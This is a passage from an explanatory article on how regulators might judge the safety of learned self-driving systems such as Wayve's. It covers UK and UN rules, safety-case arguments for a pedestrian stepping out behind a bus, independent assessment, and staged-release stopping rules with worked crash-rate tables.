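In 2018, Wayve's engineers used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a lane, rewarding it for the distance it drove before the safety driver took over. In 2019, Hawke, Shen and colleagues at the company described a network that instead learned from about 30 hours of human demonstrations and controlled both steering and speed. They tested it on 35 kilometres of unfamiliar city streets with simple traffic.

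Wayve has also published a learned simulator, GAIA-2 (2025), which generates video for several camera views at once and lets engineers specify the weather, the car's movements and the positions of other road users. Engineers could use it to create many variations of a near miss that a test car encountered only once. The published tests mostly measure how realistic and consistent the video is. For a safety case, Wayve would also need to show that its driving network responds to a generated pedestrian as it would to a real one.

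This research doesn't give a crash or takeover rate for the London cars, and published mileage figures for the service are hard to find. Without the mileage, outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on either rate, even if they assume there were no crashes or takeovers.

The service's legal status is also little evidence of whether the network is ready to drive alone. Wayve and Uber launched on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences, with a safety driver behind the wheel, so no authority had to decide whether the car would be safe without one. Like Tesla's, the service's miles are supervised, so they can reveal faults but can't show how often the policy would crash on its own.

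The government had opened a route to driverless service in May through the permits for automated passenger services that the 2024 Act created. A permit lets a company carry passengers without complying with taxi and private-hire laws written for human drivers. Permits in London also need the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The September launch didn't use this route.

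The Act's wider system of vehicle authorisation and operator licensing still needed secondary legislation when Gardner wrote in July. He expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements, while British law governs who may operate the cars and what happens when they break the rules. A British authority could therefore accept the technical evidence in a UN approval and still restrict where the service runs.

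### A pedestrian behind a bus

In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's work on safe autonomy, welcomes the UN rules as technology-neutral. A learned planner therefore has to meet the same standard as a hand-written one, even though inspectors can't read the rules it follows.

Suppose a developer claims that, on streets with a 20-mile-per-hour limit, its car avoids pedestrians who step out from behind a stopped bus at least as well as a competent and careful driver would. The developer might support the claim as follows.

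| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down and leaves room when a bus hides the pavement | Speed and clearance while passing 2,000 buses, compared with skilled drivers | The test streets, hours and weather match those in service |
| It brakes promptly once part of a person is visible | Dummies on a test track and 3,000 simulated encounters | Simulated images and brakes behave like real ones |
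| It does the same with other buses, clothing and lighting | Simulated variations, some chosen by an outside assessor | The variations include whatever would confuse the network |

Suppose also that the car has no avoidable collisions in the 3,000 simulated encounters. The zero-event bound is then one avoidable collision per 1,000 encounters. If the fleet meets 100 such pedestrians a year, that is at most one every ten years.

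This bound applies only to encounters like the simulated ones. If one real encounter in 100 involves something the simulator can't produce, such as a child half hidden by spray from a wet road, and the car fails in half of those, it will hit someone every two years on average. Running another million simulations would lower the calculated bound but not the real risk.

The first supporting claim is the hardest to establish for a learned planner. Engineers could give a hand-written planner a rule that limits the car's speed whenever a large vehicle hides the pavement. The rule might be wrong, but an inspector could read it, see what it was meant to do, check the speeds it allows, and ask what happens if the perception system misses the vehicle.

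A learned planner may slow down for all 2,000 buses without anyone knowing why. It may have learned that large vehicles can hide people, or only that human drivers slow down near the painted markings of a bus stop. Both explanations fit the test results equally well. But if a coach breaks down between stops and its passengers climb out into the road, a planner that relies on the markings might not slow down. The inertia problem in NoCrash came from a similarly misleading pattern.

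Engineers can test the claim by changing one thing at a time in a simulated scene. They could erase the bus-stop markings, then restore them and remove the bus, and compare the car's speed in each version. If the car slows down only when the markings are there, the claim is false. The claim is better supported if the car slows down only for the bus, though the result still depends on which other features the engineers thought to change.

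An explanation generated by the network is weaker evidence. Wayve's LINGO-2, from 2024, drives and generates a commentary on its driving. A comment such as "slowing for the bus" may correctly describe what the car is doing without identifying what caused it to slow down. The developer would have to show that changing the stated cause also changes the driving.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. Koopman, who also criticised Tesla's statistics, was a leading contributor. Like the UN rules, the standard sets no mileage target. It gives developers long lists of hazards and questions, and they must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment.

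The standard also asks for safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. For the bus example, the developer could record how often people step out and how far ahead of the car they are. If the safety case assumes 100 encounters a year and the fleet meets 100 in its first month, the engineers will know the assumption is wrong before anyone is hurt. In-service monitoring is therefore useful well before the fleet has had enough crashes to calculate a reliable crash rate.

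### Who chooses the evidence

An obvious weakness of a safety case is that the company seeking approval writes it. The developer picks the comparison driver, the scenarios, the simulator and the measure of success. It can produce a misleading case without lying, because engineers who spend two years looking for evidence that a car is safe will probably find plenty. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, and has argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be dangerous.

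In 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards that a competent one would have identified. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A developer of driverless cars could easily make the same assumption after a million uneventful supervised miles.

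The usual alternative is a fixed test that every car has to pass. Its results are easier to compare, and it is harder for one company to tailor to its own needs, but developers can design a system specifically to pass it. Volkswagen did so with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A learned planner could overfit a fixed test without anyone intending to cheat, because engineers keep the versions that score well. Driving benchmarks show that a good score may be a poor predictor of performance on other streets. A fixed test would also be out of date as soon as a company found a hazard that the test didn't include.

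The better approach is to keep the structured argument but give the developer fewer choices. An assessor could choose a third of the simulated scenarios and keep them secret until the software is frozen, then repeat a random sample of them on a track. The developer could also be required to commit to its comparison driver and pass marks before seeing any results. If two reasonable comparison drivers led to opposite conclusions, the safety case would have to report both.

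Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's analysis of scenarios, and authorities may also be able to ask for more tests. How thoroughly they check will depend on their staff. An authority with three specialists can't examine a large neural network's training data, its simulator and thousands of test results in much depth, and the developer will nearly always know more about the system than its assessor.

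The British Act makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or to withhold it in certain circumstances. That should discourage a company from hiding a failed test, but it does not address tests the company never thought to run.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the UN rules the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. On 15 October, governments and industry held a first workshop on applying the rules (minutes listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the group responsible for the second phase planned its first session for December in The Hague. How strictly the rules are applied will depend largely on the guidance that comes out of this work, because "competent and careful" can support either a strict assessment or a very lenient one.

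### Releasing a system in stages

Even a good safety case will contain some false assumptions. Staged release limits the harm from these assumptions by restricting how far the fleet drives before someone checks the results. A company might start with safety drivers, then run a few driverless cars in one district in dry weather, and add more cars, streets and weather conditions only after each stage goes well.

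Each stage needs a stopping rule written before it begins. Otherwise, just when the company has the most to lose by stopping, it will have to decide whether a crash is serious enough to stop for. In the following example, the limits are invented and human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles. The last three columns show the chance that the fleet has to pause during each stage, depending on how dangerous the fleet really is.

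| Driverless miles in the stage | Pause after | Half as dangerous as people | As dangerous as people | Ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 injury crashes | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 1 million | 5 injury crashes | 2% | 18% | Almost 100% |
| 10 million | 25 injury crashes | 1% | 84% | Almost 100% |

A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have about 300 injury crashes if it went straight to 10 million miles. Under these rules, it would almost certainly have no more than six, provided the company stopped the cars immediately. That total allows for one crash in the first stage, if the fleet got through it by luck, and five in the second. A good fleet would seldom have to pause.

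The early stages are much worse at catching a fleet that is only as safe as people. Such a fleet would pass the first two stages nearly four times in five, so passing them is little evidence that the system meets the careful-driver standard. Those stages protect against disasters, and only the long third stage begins to separate a good system from a mediocre one. None of the three covers enough miles to give a useful estimate of the death rate.

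Counting crashes isn't enough, either. One collision in which the car never detected the person it hit should stop the fleet until engineers know why, because every other car has the same fault. So should driving past a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance, even if nobody is hurt. Near misses can trigger an earlier review if the company has evidence that they are related to injuries.

Someone outside the company should be able to enforce the pause, and will need the company's data to do so. Three weeks after Cruise's 2023 crash, California suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of not disclosing at first that the car had dragged the victim. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. If the decision to stop the cars had relied on Cruise's account, they could have kept driving. Under the UN rules, stored driving data should be available to the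 authorities, but someone still has to request it and know what to look for.

Retraining makes the stages harder to manage. Suppose a developer such as Wayve pauses service after a crash at a junction and retrains the network with a thousand more demonstrations of similar junctions. Unless the developer can show that the rest of the driving is unchanged, the retrained network should go back to an earlier stage, with fewer cars on fewer streets. That would be expensive for a company that retrains every month, and would give developers a good reason to make smaller changes and test them more thoroughly before release.
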